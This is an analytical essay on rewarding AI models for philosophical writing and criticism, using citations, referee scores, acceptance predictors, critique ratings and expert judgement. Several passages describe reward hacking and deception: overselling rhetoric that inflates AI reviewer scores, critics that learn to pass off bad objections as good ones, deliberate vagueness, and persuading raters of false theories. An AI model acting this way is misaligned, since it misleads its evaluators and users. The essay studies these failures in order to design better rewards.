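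A model rewarded for predicted journal tier would do better to imitate contributors to leading journals. It might propose a new objection to one premise of Frankfurt's argument and place it within the recent English-language debate. It would probably avoid approaching responsibility through Buddhist accounts of the self, since elite journals rarely discuss work outside their own tradition. If the developer copied the social science experiment exactly, the judge would see only a short pitch with the findings removed. In philosophy the finding is mostly the argument, so the essay could receive the top score for its question and framing even if its reasoning was very poor.

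The crudest approach would reward a model for agreeing with most philosophers. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 59 per cent favoured compatibilism, so a compatibilist essay would earn 1 and any other would earn 0. One sentence announcing that free will is compatible with determinism would score as highly as a book. Rewarding each conclusion in proportion to its support would barely help, because a model that maximises its reward would still write a compatibilist essay every time. Polling only specialists could reverse the favoured answer on some questions, most obviously on the existence of God.

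A model trained on either citations or publication records would learn to avoid the most obvious faults, because philosophers notice bad arguments and an incoherent essay would probably attract few citations and stay out of good journals. If the developer added all three rewards together, the model would probably write a competent compatibilist essay with a catchy new case, in the style of a leading journal. The essay might be good, but once its argument was good enough to pass, the model would get more reward for finding a better name for the case than for improving the argument further.

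### Telling fashion from merit

A paper is fashionable if it has features that readers at the time favour whether or not they make it sounder. A judge can predict reception very well by recognising fashion alone. Suppose that exactly one paper in each pair is fashionable, that the fashionable paper gets more citations 83 per cent of the time, and that fashion has nothing to do with soundness. A judge that always picks the fashionable paper will be right about citations 83 per cent of the time, about as often as Tong and colleagues' best judge, but it will pick the sounder paper only 50 per cent of the time.

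A judge that had learned only fashion could also pass all of the further tests. Papers from 2025 had at most about a year and a half to gather citations, and fashions usually last longer than that. Referees and journalists follow many of the same trends as the people who cite papers. Some trends spread between fields, and one author can write both fashionable and unfashionable papers. But a judge that could recognize good work would pass the same tests, provided that good work gets cited, so these points don't show that the judge learned only fashion.

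Comparing models trained in different periods gives some evidence of whether they learn only passing trends. Gong and colleagues trained a management model on articles from 2015–2020 and tested it on articles from after June 2025. It scored 46.7 per cent, while the same kind of model trained on recent articles scored 58.3. The older model's advantage over guessing was therefore about a third smaller. Part of the gap arose because it called too many pitches exceptional, which Gong and colleagues attribute to rising standards. It also had fewer training examples. What both models learned is clearly not a passing trend, but a preference can last for decades without being right.

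Someone could train one AI judge on British philosophy journals from around 1900 and another on journals from the 1950s, then give both the same arguments about idealism. Each might predict very well how its own period received them, and the two would probably disagree about which arguments were good. That disagreement wouldn't prove that either judge had merely learned the fashion of its time, because philosophers might have discovered real objections to idealism between the two periods.

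A better test would vary soundness and fashion separately. Researchers could copy a published argument and make one step invalid, keeping the topic, style, length and conclusion the same. They could then write a fashionable and an unfashionable version of each, for instance by setting the same reasoning in a popular debate or in a neglected one. If a judge preferred the valid version 52 per cent of the time and the fashionable version 80 per cent of the time, it would have learned mostly fashion. The researchers should repeat the test after using the judge to train a writer, since a judge that spots ordinary mistakes may miss the ones a writer has learned to hide.

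Rewording papers would not be enough to remove a model's citation preferences. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, eleven models rewrote the titles and abstracts of 120 papers, and this hardly changed which papers a model chose to cite. The model evidently responded to content rather than phrasing, but content includes the topic, so the model could still favor papers on fashionable topics.

In machine learning, researchers could already try a rough version of this test. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,099 research proposals reconstructed from conference submissions, with the referees' separate scores for soundness. If citation training made a judge better at predicting citations but no better at identifying sound proposals, the judge would have learned only about reception. However, the referees' scores are also opinions and may reflect some of the same fashions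 as citations.

Researchers can plant an invalid step in an argument and know which version is worse, but they can't do the same with most disputed premises. To test whether a judge recognises the truth about Jones's responsibility, they would need to know which of two opposing essays was right about it, and philosophers still disagree about that.

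## Training AI on referees' scores and reviews

A citation count shows that other authors used a paper but not what they thought of it. Referees give reasons for their verdicts. Philosophy journals almost always keep referees' reports private, but the machine-learning conference ICLR publishes its reviews, including those of rejected papers, so most AI reviewers learn from reviews of machine-learning papers.

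Developers have used such reviews to reward models either for writing what human referees would have written or for making correct and important criticisms, whether or not any referee made them.

### Rewarding resemblance

Zeng, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *ReviewRL*, trained a model to review papers and rate them out of 10. Half of the reward depended mainly on how close the model's rating came to the average human rating:

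closeness = exp(−(human average − model's rating)² / 2σ²)

σ sets how fast the reward falls. If σ is 1, a rating one point off earns 0.61 and a rating two points off earns 0.14. For the other half, a second language model compared the review with a reference, such as a summary of the human referees' reports, and awarded 1 if it chose the new review and 0 if not.

If all of a paper's referees missed a serious error, a model that found the error and lowered its rating would lose reward on the half that depends on the rating. A model can also do fairly well without reading closely, because most human averages in the training data were between 5 and 6. When Zeng and colleagues started reinforcement learning without fine-tuning the model first, it rated nearly everything about 6. Rewarding the rating alone produced generic reviews. When they fine-tuned the model first and used both halves of the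 reward, the rank correlation between its ratings and the human averages rose from 0.34 before reinforcement learning to 0.63 after it.

Newer systems keep parts of this design. *ProReviewer* (2026) still rewards closeness to the average human score. *REM-CTX* (2026) adds up nine scores for features such as criticism, praise and discussion of methods, none of which measures whether a criticism is correct. *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (2026) describes CycleResearcher, which trains one model to mimic referees' scores and uses that model's scores as the reward for a second model that writes papers. A developer who wanted to train a model to write philosophy using referees' verdicts would probably do much the same, and the model would learn to satisfy the referees' bad standards as well as their good ones.

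### Rewarding good criticisms

For *PaperCritic*, Ryu, Cho and colleagues (November 2026) collected 23,215 separate criticisms of 989 ICLR submissions. Human referees wrote 62 per cent of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote the rest. A criticism counted as sound if its premises were correct according to the submission or to knowledge in the field. It counted as substantive if it raised at least a moderate concern that one of the submission's main claims, or the central evidence for it, might not hold.

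GPT-5.4 supplied the labels. The table's last two columns are approximate, and follow from the authorship shares that Ryu and colleagues report.

| Label | All criticisms | Human-written | Written by GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound and substantive | 27.1% | 12% | 52% |
| Sound but not substantive | 27.9% | 30% | 25% |
| Not sound | 45.0% | 58% | 23% |

The 45 per cent includes 19 per cent that GPT-5.4 was uncertain about, so it labelled only 26 per cent clearly unsound. A model trained to imitate the human reviews would still learn from many criticisms that GPT-5.4 rejected.

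The gap between the human referees and GPT-5.2 may be partly an artefact, because the labeller was a later model from the same company and may make the same mistakes. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) instead had 45 scientists rate 2,960 criticisms of papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. The scientists judged 60.0 per cent of GPT-5.2's criticisms correct, significant and well supported, against 48.2 per cent for the top-rated human referee of each paper. But the AI reviewers made incorrect criticisms more often than those top-rated referees. The study therefore gives more support to the finding that GPT-5.2 raises important problems than to the finding that it is rarely wrong, although the average referee is presumably less accurate than the top-rated one.

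To check GPT-5.4's labels, Ryu and colleagues had three human annotators label 226 criticisms from seven submissions. The annotators' labels for whether a criticism was both sound and substantive correlated at 0.60 with each other and at 0.62 with the model's. If each annotator passes 27 per cent of criticisms, a correlation of 0.60 means that when one passes a criticism, another will pass it about 71 per cent of the time. Referees agree much less about whole papers, so asking about one criticism at a time seems to help. But the check measures only agreement, and the annotators and the model could all be making the same mistakes.

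The reward combines two quantities. Precision is the share of the model's criticisms that are sound and substantive. Recall is the share of the sound and substantive criticisms already on file for that paper that the model's review covers. The reward is their harmonic mean, called F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose there are six good criticisms on file. A review whose only criticism is good and matches one of the six has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.17, so its reward is 0.29. A review with eight criticisms, four of them good, that covers three of the six gets 0.50. Both parts of the reward are necessary. When Ryu and colleagues stopped rewarding coverage, the model became very cautious and its recall fell from 51.4 to 10.3 per cent. When they stopped checking soundness, its precision fell from 47.4 to 13.1 per cent, because it had learned to make serious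 accusations largely regardless of whether they were true.

The finished model, PaperCritic, had an average F1 of 45.1 on 100 new papers. Versions of the same small model trained by more conventional methods, such as rewarding reviews for resembling reference reviews or for being preferred to human ones, scored 23.7 at best. The far larger Claude Opus 5 scored 39.1. It covered 73.8 per cent of the recorded good criticisms, but only 29.3 per cent of its own criticisms passed.

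PaperCritic had an advantage because the test used the measure it was trained to raise, and the grader was the model that had labelled its training data. When Ryu and colleagues repeated the test with a Google model as the grader, PaperCritic's score barely changed, at 44.4. In a small human comparison, five of seven experts preferred its review to one by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the strongest rival. The improvement over imitation therefore looks real, though more than half of PaperCritic's criticisms still failed to meet the standard.

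Reinforcement learning also changed how the model wrote. Almost none of its criticisms contained the words "can you" before training, and 72 per cent did afterwards. Criticisms with that phrase were more likely to be judged sound. Ryu and colleagues leave the cause open, but one likely reason is that a request for more evidence asserts very little, so it is unlikely to rest on a false premise. Some of these requests are excellent criticisms, but others may let the model get credit for a worry it could not have defended as an objection.

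### Faulty logic and favourable framing

A reward for writing papers is only as good as the reviewer's ability to notice their flaws. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, Dycke and Gurevych (2025) altered nearly 150 machine-learning papers so that the results no longer supported the conclusions. In one paper, a claim to outperform certain earlier methods became a claim to outperform all existing models, which the experiments did not support. They compared AI reviews of the original and altered versions and found that the flaws had no significant effect on how critical the reviews were, how much they discussed soundness or what score they gave.

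Those reviewers are now more than a year old, but an August 2026 audit, *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, also found that AI reviewers missed errors, gave inflated scores and described figures they had not been shown.

The way a paper is presented affects the ratings AI reviewers give it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, measured this bias by having five AI reviewers rate 120 ICLR submissions and 4,080 rewritten versions meant to keep the scientific content the same. Most rewrites changed one feature of the presentation, in one of two opposite directions. The table gives the average change in the overall rating, on a scale that goes up to 10.

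| Feature | More of it | Less of it |
|---|---|---|
| Emphasis on favourable evidence | +0.29 | −0.30 |
| Assertive claims of novelty | +0.19 | −0.35 |
| Broad claims about scope | +0.14 | −0.29 |
| Signposting of contributions | +0.19 | +0.05 |
| Formal technical language | +0.14 | +0.03 |
| Sophisticated vocabulary and syntax | +0.02 | +0.01 |

These modest shifts can matter near a threshold. The share of ratings of 6 or higher, counted in the study as at least a weak acceptance, was 13 percentage points higher with more emphasis on the evidence than with less, and 12 points higher with assertive than with cautious claims of novelty.

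Rhetorical rewrites did not always raise scores. Under the standard instructions, the twelve kinds of single-feature rewrite raised Qwen 3.5 Flash's ratings by about 0.1 on average and lowered Claude Sonnet 5's by 0.22. Rewrites that combined all six favourable changes gained 0.38 on average when Claude Opus 4.8 wrote them but only 0.03 when GPT-5.5 did. Low initial ratings tended to rise and high ones to fall, partly because extreme ratings tend to be less extreme the second time. Li and colleagues also tried stricter instructions, which told the reviewers not to reward presentation unless it changed the scientific assessment. These lowered the average rating by 1.36 points but did not consistently make the reviewers less sensitive to rhetoric.

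Some of what the study counts as bias may be a correct response to a changed claim. The rewriting models were told to preserve the content, but the automatic checks covered only things like citations, equations and figures. In Yang and Wang's pilot for *Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement* (2026), all 28 rewrites of whole papers failed the checks for preserved content, for instance because a rewrite dropped a hedge or presented a plan as an achievement. If this also happened in the rhetoric study, some papers really did claim more after the rewrite. A good reviewer might then have rated them lower, though, for claiming more than the evidence supported.

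### Predicting acceptance

A developer could skip the reviews and train a model on the decision alone. In *PaperScorer*, Konan, Liu and Liu (2026) removed authors' names and other giveaways from papers, then trained models to predict whether a conference had accepted them. The best model, which used images of the pages, was correct for about 68 per cent of ICLR papers in a test where half had been accepted. Konan and colleagues estimate very roughly that even an ideal predictor would reach only about 80 per cent, because committees often disagree about the same paper. Accuracy was close to chance for papers with middling referee ratings.

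A simple statistical model that used features such as length, references to figures and vocabulary was right 61 per cent of the time. When Konan and colleagues shrank each paper to a single image, the share of its text that a model could read fell from about 80 to 30 per cent, but accuracy fell only from 68.3 to 66.1 per cent. They suspect that their model relies partly on a paper's overall look, though they can't yet explain why it favours one paper over another. Good researchers may well also produce good figures, so a paper's look could be a fair clue to quality in existing papers but still be a very bad thing to reward.

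Yang and Wang's main experiment shows why a predictor's accuracy is a poor guide to its effect as a reward. They built a simple classifier from word frequencies and basic counts. Given one accepted and one rejected paper, it scored the accepted one higher 70 per cent of the time, against 72 per cent for a text-only version of PaperScorer, and the two ranked existing papers similarly (a correlation of 0.73). But when they tested which rewritten paragraphs raised each model's score for the same paper, the correlation was about zero. Two versions of PaperScorer trained on different collections of papers had a correlation of 0.60 on whole papers but only 0.05 on the rewrites.

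The rewrites changed PaperScorer's scores by little more than one point in 100 on average, and adding a single space changed them about half as much, so most of the preferences may be noise. A model trained for thousands of steps could still exploit these preferences. Yang and Wang also deleted results from papers, and the effect was not detectably different from that of deleting background material. Many of the deletions also left the papers incoherent, so they don't conclude that the predictors are insensitive to evidence.

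### A referee for philosophy

We can only infer what such a reward would do in philosophy. Philosophy differs from machine learning most in which criticisms anyone can check. Suppose an essay uses Frankfurt's case to argue that Jones is responsible although he could not have done otherwise. One referee complains that the essay misquotes Frankfurt, another that its conclusion needs a premise the author never states, and a third that Jones isn't responsible at all. A labeller can check the misquotation against Frankfurt's paper and the missing premise by logic, but can't use "knowledge in the field" to settle whether Jones is responsible, because philosophers disagree about it.

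A careful labeller would mark the complaint about Jones as uncertain, and under Ryu and colleagues' rule an uncertain criticism gets no reward. A critic trained this way on philosophy would learn to avoid criticizing disputed premises, or to ask questions like "can you say more about why Jones is responsible?" A less careful labeller would judge the complaint by its own view of free will, and the critic would learn that view.

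Presentation is also harder to separate from argument in philosophy than in machine learning. A machine-learning author can describe a result more confidently without changing the numbers in the table. A philosopher who changes "all" to "most", or "this shows" to "this suggests", has changed the thesis or the support claimed for it, and a referee may be right to change the score. Examples are even harder to separate from the argument. Judith Thomson's violinist persuades many readers partly because the story is vivid, and philosophers can reasonably disagree about whether a duller case with the same structure would be an equally good argument. A rhetoric study in philosophy could keep a list of numbered premises fixed and vary the prose around them, but it would leave out much of what philosophers do to make a premise believable.

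Rewarding a writer with philosophy referees' scores would most likely produce narrow, hedged and well-signposted papers. This prediction is based on the incentive that human authors already have to claim less. Rewarding a writer for avoiding sound and substantive criticisms might not help, because a criticism is substantive only if it threatens one of the paper's main claims, and a writer could avoid such criticisms by claiming very little.

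Li and colleagues' results support only part of this prediction. Their AI reviewers rewarded signposting but marked papers down for cautious claims of novelty and narrow claims about scope. This may be because reviewers of machine-learning papers have different tastes from philosophy referees. If that isn't the reason, using a general-purpose AI reviewer as the reward would train a model to oversell its arguments, whereas a reward trained on human philosophers' verdicts would make it timid.

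Such training would probably also improve many of the model's essays, even if it made them more cautious. Philosophy referees reject papers for invalid arguments, misreadings and ignorance of the literature, and a model that lost reward for these faults would learn to avoid at least the ones its referee could detect.

The weak point is that an AI referee may not detect these faults. Dycke and Gurevych's experiment suggests that an untrained one often wouldn't, and they stress that a paper can be convincing without being sound. PaperCritic's results suggest that training can help, perhaps even outside science. It was tested on contracts in which other researchers had planted legal conflicts. Training raised the share of conflicts it found from 15 to 37 per cent, although only about 15 per cent of its criticisms matched a planted conflict. Finding such conflicts is more like checking a philosophical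 argument for contradictions than checking an experiment.

Adding AI referees would help less than adding human ones. In Kim and colleagues' study, the criticisms of two AI reviewers overlapped by 21 per cent on average, compared with 3 per cent for two human referees. A writer that learned to get an invalid step past one AI referee would therefore be more likely to get it past another.

Ignorance of the literature needs a different remedy. Ryu and colleagues removed every criticism that cited outside work, so their reward would not penalize a philosophy essay for repeating a published argument or ignoring a famous reply to it. Zeng and colleagues' reviewer searches for related papers before it writes, and its reviews were less accurate without the search. A philosophy version would need access to books and subscription journals, where most of the replies are published.

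## Training AI on ratings of single arguments

PaperCritic's labeller could check many criticisms against the submission or against accepted facts about machine learning. Debates about free will or God offer few such facts, but Cooper and colleagues think people can still judge single arguments in them. Their September 2025 paper presents a dataset of short texts, critiques of those texts, and human ratings of the critiques. Two people who disagree about whether utilitarianism is true might agree that a particular objection to it fails. A model could then learn from their ratings without anyone specifying which moral theory is correct.

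The dataset is for conceptual questions, which people can usefully argue about but have no agreed way to settle. One example is which requirements a good voting system should meet. Mathematicians can settle by proof whether a given list of requirements is consistent, so that question is not conceptual in this sense.

Each critique responds to one particular text, because an objection's force depends on what the other person has said. Suppose Alice proposes utilitarianism and Bob objects that it fails when amounts of happiness are infinite. If Alice has limited her claim to finite cases, Bob's objection is nearly irrelevant, and people can see this whatever they think of utilitarianism.

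### What the raters score

The dataset has 442 texts, called positions, with 951 critiques and 1,458 ratings. The positions come mainly from books, blogs, magazines, student essays and language models, and cover topics such as ethics, decision theory, AI safety and politics. Language models wrote about half of the critiques. A rater typically spends 5 to 15 minutes on a short position and critique, and gives seven scores between 0 and 1.

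| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How much the position would lose if the claims under attack were false |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims |
| Correctness | How much of the critique is true |
| Clarity | Whether a careful reader can pin down what the critique means |
| Dead weight | How much of the critique contributes nothing to it |
| Single issue | Whether the critique keeps to one point |
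| Overall | How good the critique is as a whole |

Centrality times strength gives the share of the position that the critique refutes. For example, suppose a position is that X and Y are independent, that each is 50 per cent likely, and that either would establish Z. Z is then 75 per cent likely. If X were false, Z's probability would fall by a third, to 50 per cent, so an attack on X has a centrality of 1/3. A critique that makes X half as likely has a strength of 1/2. The product is 1/6, which is the proportion by which Z's probability falls, from 75 to 62.5 per cent.

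Raters start with this product and adjust it for insight, clarity and errors to get the overall score. Appeals to authority add nothing to strength, so if a critic only points out that most philosophers reject dualism, the critique gets a strength of 0.

### Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

One argument is meant to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises, which many philosophers think is impossible. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and that everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true. It concludes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. The conclusion follows, and both premises look like descriptions, one of what a person believes and the other of how accurate her beliefs are.

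One critique is that the premise about Bertie already contains an "ought". Three raters gave this critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05. The critique is mistaken because the premise only reports that Aunt Dahlia holds a moral belief, and a reader can accept the report without sharing the belief, just as an atheist can accept that the Pope believes in God. The critique still got full marks for centrality, because the argument would fail if the critique were right.

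A better critique targets the premise that everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true. The argument works only if this premise implies the moral claim that people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do. The same raters gave this critique 0.95, 1 and 1.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 gave the bad critique 0.9, on the grounds that the premise about Bertie "smuggles in normative content". Cooper and colleagues call this a fairly typical failure, in which a model reaches a wrong verdict without thinking very much. If a developer had trained a critic with Opus 4's scores as the reward, the critic could have received nearly the maximum for this bad critique.

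Even the better critique is open to dispute. If Aunt Dahlia had beliefs only about the weather, the premise that all her beliefs are true would have no moral consequences. A defender could therefore call it an ordinary factual generalisation that yields a moral conclusion only when combined with the fact that she has a moral belief. Whether such a premise counts as factual depends on where one draws the line between "is" and "ought", which is what the argument is about. All three raters gave the critique a strength of 1, which means complete refutation. They may well be right, but some philosophers would disagree.

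### Agreement before and after discussion

To find out how far raters agree, four people rated the same 52 critiques and two others rated some of them, all without seeing each other's scores. They then spent seven or eight hours in two meetings discussing their disagreements, with instructions to change a score only because of a point about the argument, not just because others disagreed.

Cooper and colleagues measured how far each rater's scores were from the group's average final scores, using a weighted average of the gaps on the separate scores. The raters' distances ranged from 0.081 to 0.127 before the discussion and from 0.058 to 0.069 afterwards. OpenAI's GPT-5, the best model they tested, was 0.169 away.

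The comparison with GPT-5 favours the humans, because their own scores make up the average and they had discussed the critiques together. Their advantage is smaller but still clear on the 209 critiques that both Emery Cooper, the main rater, and Caspar Oesterheld rated. His ratings differed from her first ratings by 0.139 on average, while GPT-5's differed from them by 0.208.

Much of the initial disagreement was apparently due to slips. Before the meetings, Cooper rechecked most of her ratings with the best AI judges' verdicts at hand, and her distance from the eventual average fell from 0.123 to 0.077. She thought rechecking had helped much more than seeing the AI verdicts. Projects that can't hold long meetings could get some of the same benefit by asking people to rate everything twice.

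After hours of discussion, only three large disagreements remained. One was about a critique of the view that poverty doesn't make people less free because only interference by other people can. The critique compares someone born without legs to someone whose government removed their legs just after birth. Both face the same constraints, so it seems odd to call only the second unfree to walk. Cooper gave this critique 0.35 overall and the other three raters gave it between 0.70 and 0.78, because they differed over how compelling the comparison was.

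### Whether arguments are easier to judge than conclusions

Cooper and colleagues' evidence for the premise behind the dataset is that raters largely agreed about the strength of one critique despite holding opposite views on whether its conclusion was correct. They also found that differences of interpretation caused far more trouble than differences over conclusions. They note that both sides of a philosophical debate often acknowledge the same arguments as important, which is why textbooks can teach them. A direct test of the premise would ask the same people to rate both critiques and conclusions, then compare how much they disagreed about each, but Cooper and colleagues don't report one.

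This evidence is encouraging but limited. The average critique scored just over 0.3 overall, so many were weak. People with very different philosophies can agree that an objection is confused, but as the death penalty experiment suggests, they may agree much less about a strong objection to something they believe. Raters also can't judge some critiques separately from the conclusions. If a position assumes that God exists and a critique denies it, a rater has to take a view on whether God exists to score the critique's strength.

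The premise is therefore probably true of critiques that depend on logic or interpretation, and much less true of those that depend on a disputed intuition. Researchers could measure the difference by having compatibilists and their opponents rate the same critiques of Frankfurt's argument. If the two camps' average ratings differed by 0.05, it would hardly matter whose ratings were used for training, but if they differed by 0.4, a model trained on compatibilists' ratings would be learning compatibilism. Twenty philosophers could each rate 100 critiques in about 330 hours in total, at ten minutes per critique, which would cost little by the standards of AI development.

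For now, a model trained on the dataset would mostly learn one person's judgement. Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques, while the next most active rater, Oesterheld, rated 211. One careful rater may well be better than many hurried ones, and a model could learn skills from her, such as distinguishing a moral belief from a report of one. But more ratings from the same person reduce only random errors. If the low score for the comparison about legs reflected a general tendency to discount such cases, the model would learn to discount them too, however many critiques she rated. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that different raters might have produced different results.

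### How well models rated the critiques

The main test of AI judges used pairs of critiques of the same position. A model's loss was zero if it ranked the pair in the same order as Cooper had, the gap between her two overall scores if it reversed the order, and half that gap if it rated both the same. Averaged over 255 positions, the loss was 0.080 for GPT-5, 0.083 for OpenAI's o3-pro and 0.090 for Claude Opus 4.1, compared with 0.173 for random guessing.

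Random guessing gets half of the order wrong, so a model could have lost at most about 0.346. GPT-5 lost 23 per cent of that. The weakest models, such as GPT-4.1 nano, did no better than chance.

Extended reasoning, in which a model writes out its reasoning at length before answering, made little difference. In ten comparisons of the same or closely related models with and without it, the reasoning version did better in six, worse in three and equally well in one. Most of the differences were small. Cooper and colleagues suspect that companies train this kind of reasoning mainly on mathematics and code, and that it doesn't carry over to conceptual questions.

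These models all date from 2025 or earlier. Newer models generally beat older ones from the same company, so current models would probably score better. Whether they would also make a good source of reward is less certain. Measured by mean squared error, only a few of the leading models predicted Cooper's overall scores better than giving every critique the average score would. A model could also do well by recognising who wrote a critique, because the long critiques the researchers wrote were almost always strong and the AI-written ones were often weak. A critic trained to score well with such a model might learn to imitate the researchers' prose.

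### What a critic would learn

If a developer rewards a model according to how highly people rate its critiques, the model is most likely to learn to deceive when it critiques the best arguments. Pointing out an obvious error is the easiest way to earn a high rating, but when the model can find no error in a position, it can earn a high rating only by writing a bad objection that the rater mistakes for a good one.

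For example, suppose half of all positions contain a serious error and half contain none. An honest critic finds every error and says it found none in the rest, so its average reward is 0.5. A less scrupulous critic also finds every error, but it writes clever bad objections to the sound positions, and raters accept 30 per cent of them. Training would favour this second critic because its average reward is 0.65, even though 23 per cent of its successful critiques are wrong.

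The rubric's clarity score offers some protection. Cooper and colleagues included it partly because people can make an argument so convoluted that nobody can find the mistake in it. But the score depends on whether a reader can eventually work out what a critique means, not on how easily. A dense proof can get full marks, and so could an objection with twelve precise steps and a mistake in the ninth, if the rater had only fifteen minutes to find it. A better remedy would be to reward the model for correctly reporting that it has found no serious problem, which would require someone to rate positions as well as critiques.

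Rewarding critiques that nobody manages to answer would be worse. Almost any claim about the world is open to the objection that we might be dreaming, and philosophers have never agreed on a reply. A model could repeat this objection to every position and be rewarded each time without finding an error. Human raters would give the objection little credit, because the rubric tells them to mark down very generic points.

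### What a writer would learn

A developer might also reward a model for writing positions that survive criticism. Under the survival formula, survival is evidence for a thesis only if true theses are more likely to survive than false ones. The model could make its theses more likely to survive without making them more likely to be true.

One of the rubric's rules would help it do so. If a position is ambiguous, raters should mainly consider the plausible interpretation on which the critique does worst. Suppose a critic has an independent 50 per cent chance of refuting each interpretation. A position with one clear meaning would be refuted half the time, but one with two equally plausible meanings only a quarter of the time, because the critic must refute both. The rule is good for training critics, who should respond to what an author may reasonably have meant, but using it to reward writers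 would encourage them to be vague.

Raters also give less credit to a critique if anyone who held the position would obviously already know about the problem. A writer could exploit this by mentioning every problem in passing and answering none. The developer would need separate scores for how clear the position is, how much it claims and whether it answers the problems it raises. Human referees already look for these qualities, and raters may not agree about them any more than referees do.

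### AI answers in a blind test

In one small experiment, readers already preferred AI-written philosophy to human-written philosophy. In *Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?*, Meng, Ye and colleagues (2025) asked philosophers and philosophy students in each of three years to rate answers to philosophical questions without knowing who had written them. One task was to construct a rigorous argument that we have free will. The raters had proposed the questions themselves, choosing ones they thought would best distinguish humans from AI. The table gives the average scores out of 5.

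| Year | Model | AI answers | Human answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-3.5 | 2.85 | 3.45 |
| 2024 | GPT-4 | 3.75 | 3.82 |
| 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 4.35 | 3.91 |

The human answers came from 11 professors, who each answered one question a year, while the model answered every question. With so few human answers, two bad ones could account for the whole difference in 2025. If the other nine professors had matched the AI's average, two answers scoring about 1.9 would have pulled the human average down to 3.91. Meng and colleagues report no significance tests and say their data analysis is ongoing. The professors received only 40 yuan a year, so they may not have tried very hard.

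The 16 original raters included nine students and only four professors, and four raters had dropped out by 2025. The group designed its own criteria, which were accuracy, clarity, coherence, argumentative rigour, philosophical depth and originality. In 2025 the AI scored higher on all six, with its largest lead on coherence (4.7 to 4.0) and its smallest on originality (3.8 to 3.6). None of the criteria concerned whether an answer's conclusion was true, since accuracy covered only whether the writer had stated concepts correctly.

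In interviews, participants in the same group said that AI lacked originality and real philosophical understanding. Meng and colleagues suggest that the criteria missed some of what philosophers value, such as a willingness to challenge a question's premises. The raters may also have been prejudiced against work they knew came from AI. The format is another possible explanation. One participant who had challenged an AI's argument about free will complained that the AI only repeated its original points. A rater who reads one finished answer and can't reply wouldn't notice that weakness.

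The model already scored close to the maximum on clarity and coherence, so if a developer used these ratings as a reward, most of the remaining gains would come from depth and originality. Students may find it hard to tell whether an idea is original or just new to them.

### Relying on expert judgement

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, is fairly hopeful about training AI on human judgement. He proposes aiming for philosophy that humans would endorse on reflection, which may or may not be correct in some further sense. He expects sufficiently advanced AIs to be capable of producing it, and thinks the main difficulty will be getting them to do so.

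He recommends training on examples from the best human philosophers, especially examples of people applying a concept to a new case rather than the theoretical arguments in most academic papers. He also wants experts to evaluate reasoning that they couldn't have produced themselves. The better critique of Aunt Dahlia's argument shows why this might work, because many readers who would never have thought of it can see its force once they read it. Finally, he wants researchers to study how models generalise, for instance by letting them reflect on their own ethical views in a contained setting and observing which views they reach.

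Carlsmith thinks points of consensus among philosophers feel much less like "ground truth" than empirical results do. A developer can find out where philosophers agree without learning whether they are right.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI and philosophy for years, commented on Carlsmith's essay that human feedback is slow, expensive and has no ultimately trustworthy grounding. Rating a million critiques at ten minutes each would take one person more than 80 working years. Developers would therefore train a reward model on a small sample, and the critic could exploit the reward model's mistakes as well as the raters'.

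Dai made a similar point in an earlier post, *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?*. Image generators at the time often drew hands with too many fingers. Dai expected developers to solve that problem, because anyone can recognise a badly drawn hand and take more photographs of real ones. Good philosophy, by contrast, is scarce, slow to produce and hard to recognise. He also worried that partial progress might lead people to trust AI philosophers that had improved more in appearance than in substance.

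Dai also objects that human evaluation is not safe against an AI that is much better at optimising than people are. One of Carlsmith's own examples supports this. He imagines an AI that knows how a person's answer to a question will change with the way the AI presents it. The answer then depends on the presentation the AI chooses, and so would the person's rating of the AI's argument.

Dai's other main objection is that much of human philosophy, including its methods, must be wrong, because philosophers disagree so much. This is a stronger objection to training on conclusions than to training on arguments, since a model can learn careful reasoning from a good argument for a false claim. But philosophers also disagree about what good reasoning looks like. A commenter on Dai's earlier post imagined a model that wrote like the French philosopher Jacques Derrida. Analytic philosophers would call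 its work bad philosophy, and some philosophers in Derrida's tradition would say the same of a model that wrote like an analytic philosopher. Dai replied that if nobody works out what makes philosophy good before AI becomes very powerful, developers will probably filter the training data by their own taste. Under Cooper and colleagues' rubric, raters read texts fairly literally and give higher scores for precision, which favours analytic philosophy.

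Training a model to sound plausible can also reward it for persuading people of false theories. People who start out confused about philosophy can come to find very different outlooks convincing, depending on what they read first and who they talk to. A sufficiently persuasive model could lead four readers to four incompatible theories of ethics and get a high rating from each, even though at most one of the theories is true.

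Some reliance on plausibility is hard to avoid. A developer who trains on good textbooks has to choose the textbooks, and one who rewards consistency has to decide which of two inconsistent claims the model should give up. Philosophers also judge their own ideas by how plausible they seem, but this is less dangerous because a philosopher is usually no better at persuading herself than at noticing her own mistakes. The danger grows when an argument's writer is much more capable than its judge.

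*Can AI do philosophy?*, from the research organisation Forethought, is more optimistic. It points out that humans know many things they can't directly verify, and that philosophers rarely need experiments, so progress could be fast once AIs are good at reasoning. This seems right about how quickly AIs could produce arguments, but human raters wouldn't get any faster, so more arguments would go unchecked.

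In a discussion on Forethought's newsletter, one participant suggested training models on cases where we are confident of the right answer, even though nobody can verify it. The bad critique of Aunt Dahlia's argument is one such case. Another participant replied that knowing how to reason involves more than extrapolating from labelled examples, and that we should also ask whether the AI's basic philosophical standards are plausible in their own right. People can also be confident and wrong, as past attitudes to slavery show. Still, the clear cases would at least make a useful test, because a model that fails on them is unlikely to do well on the disputed ones.

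Developers could use expert judgement only for such tests, not for training. Training would then not directly reward models for exploiting the experts' weaknesses. But if a company trained twenty models and released the one philosophers rated highest, it would still be selecting for whatever the philosophers liked, including anything they liked for bad reasons.
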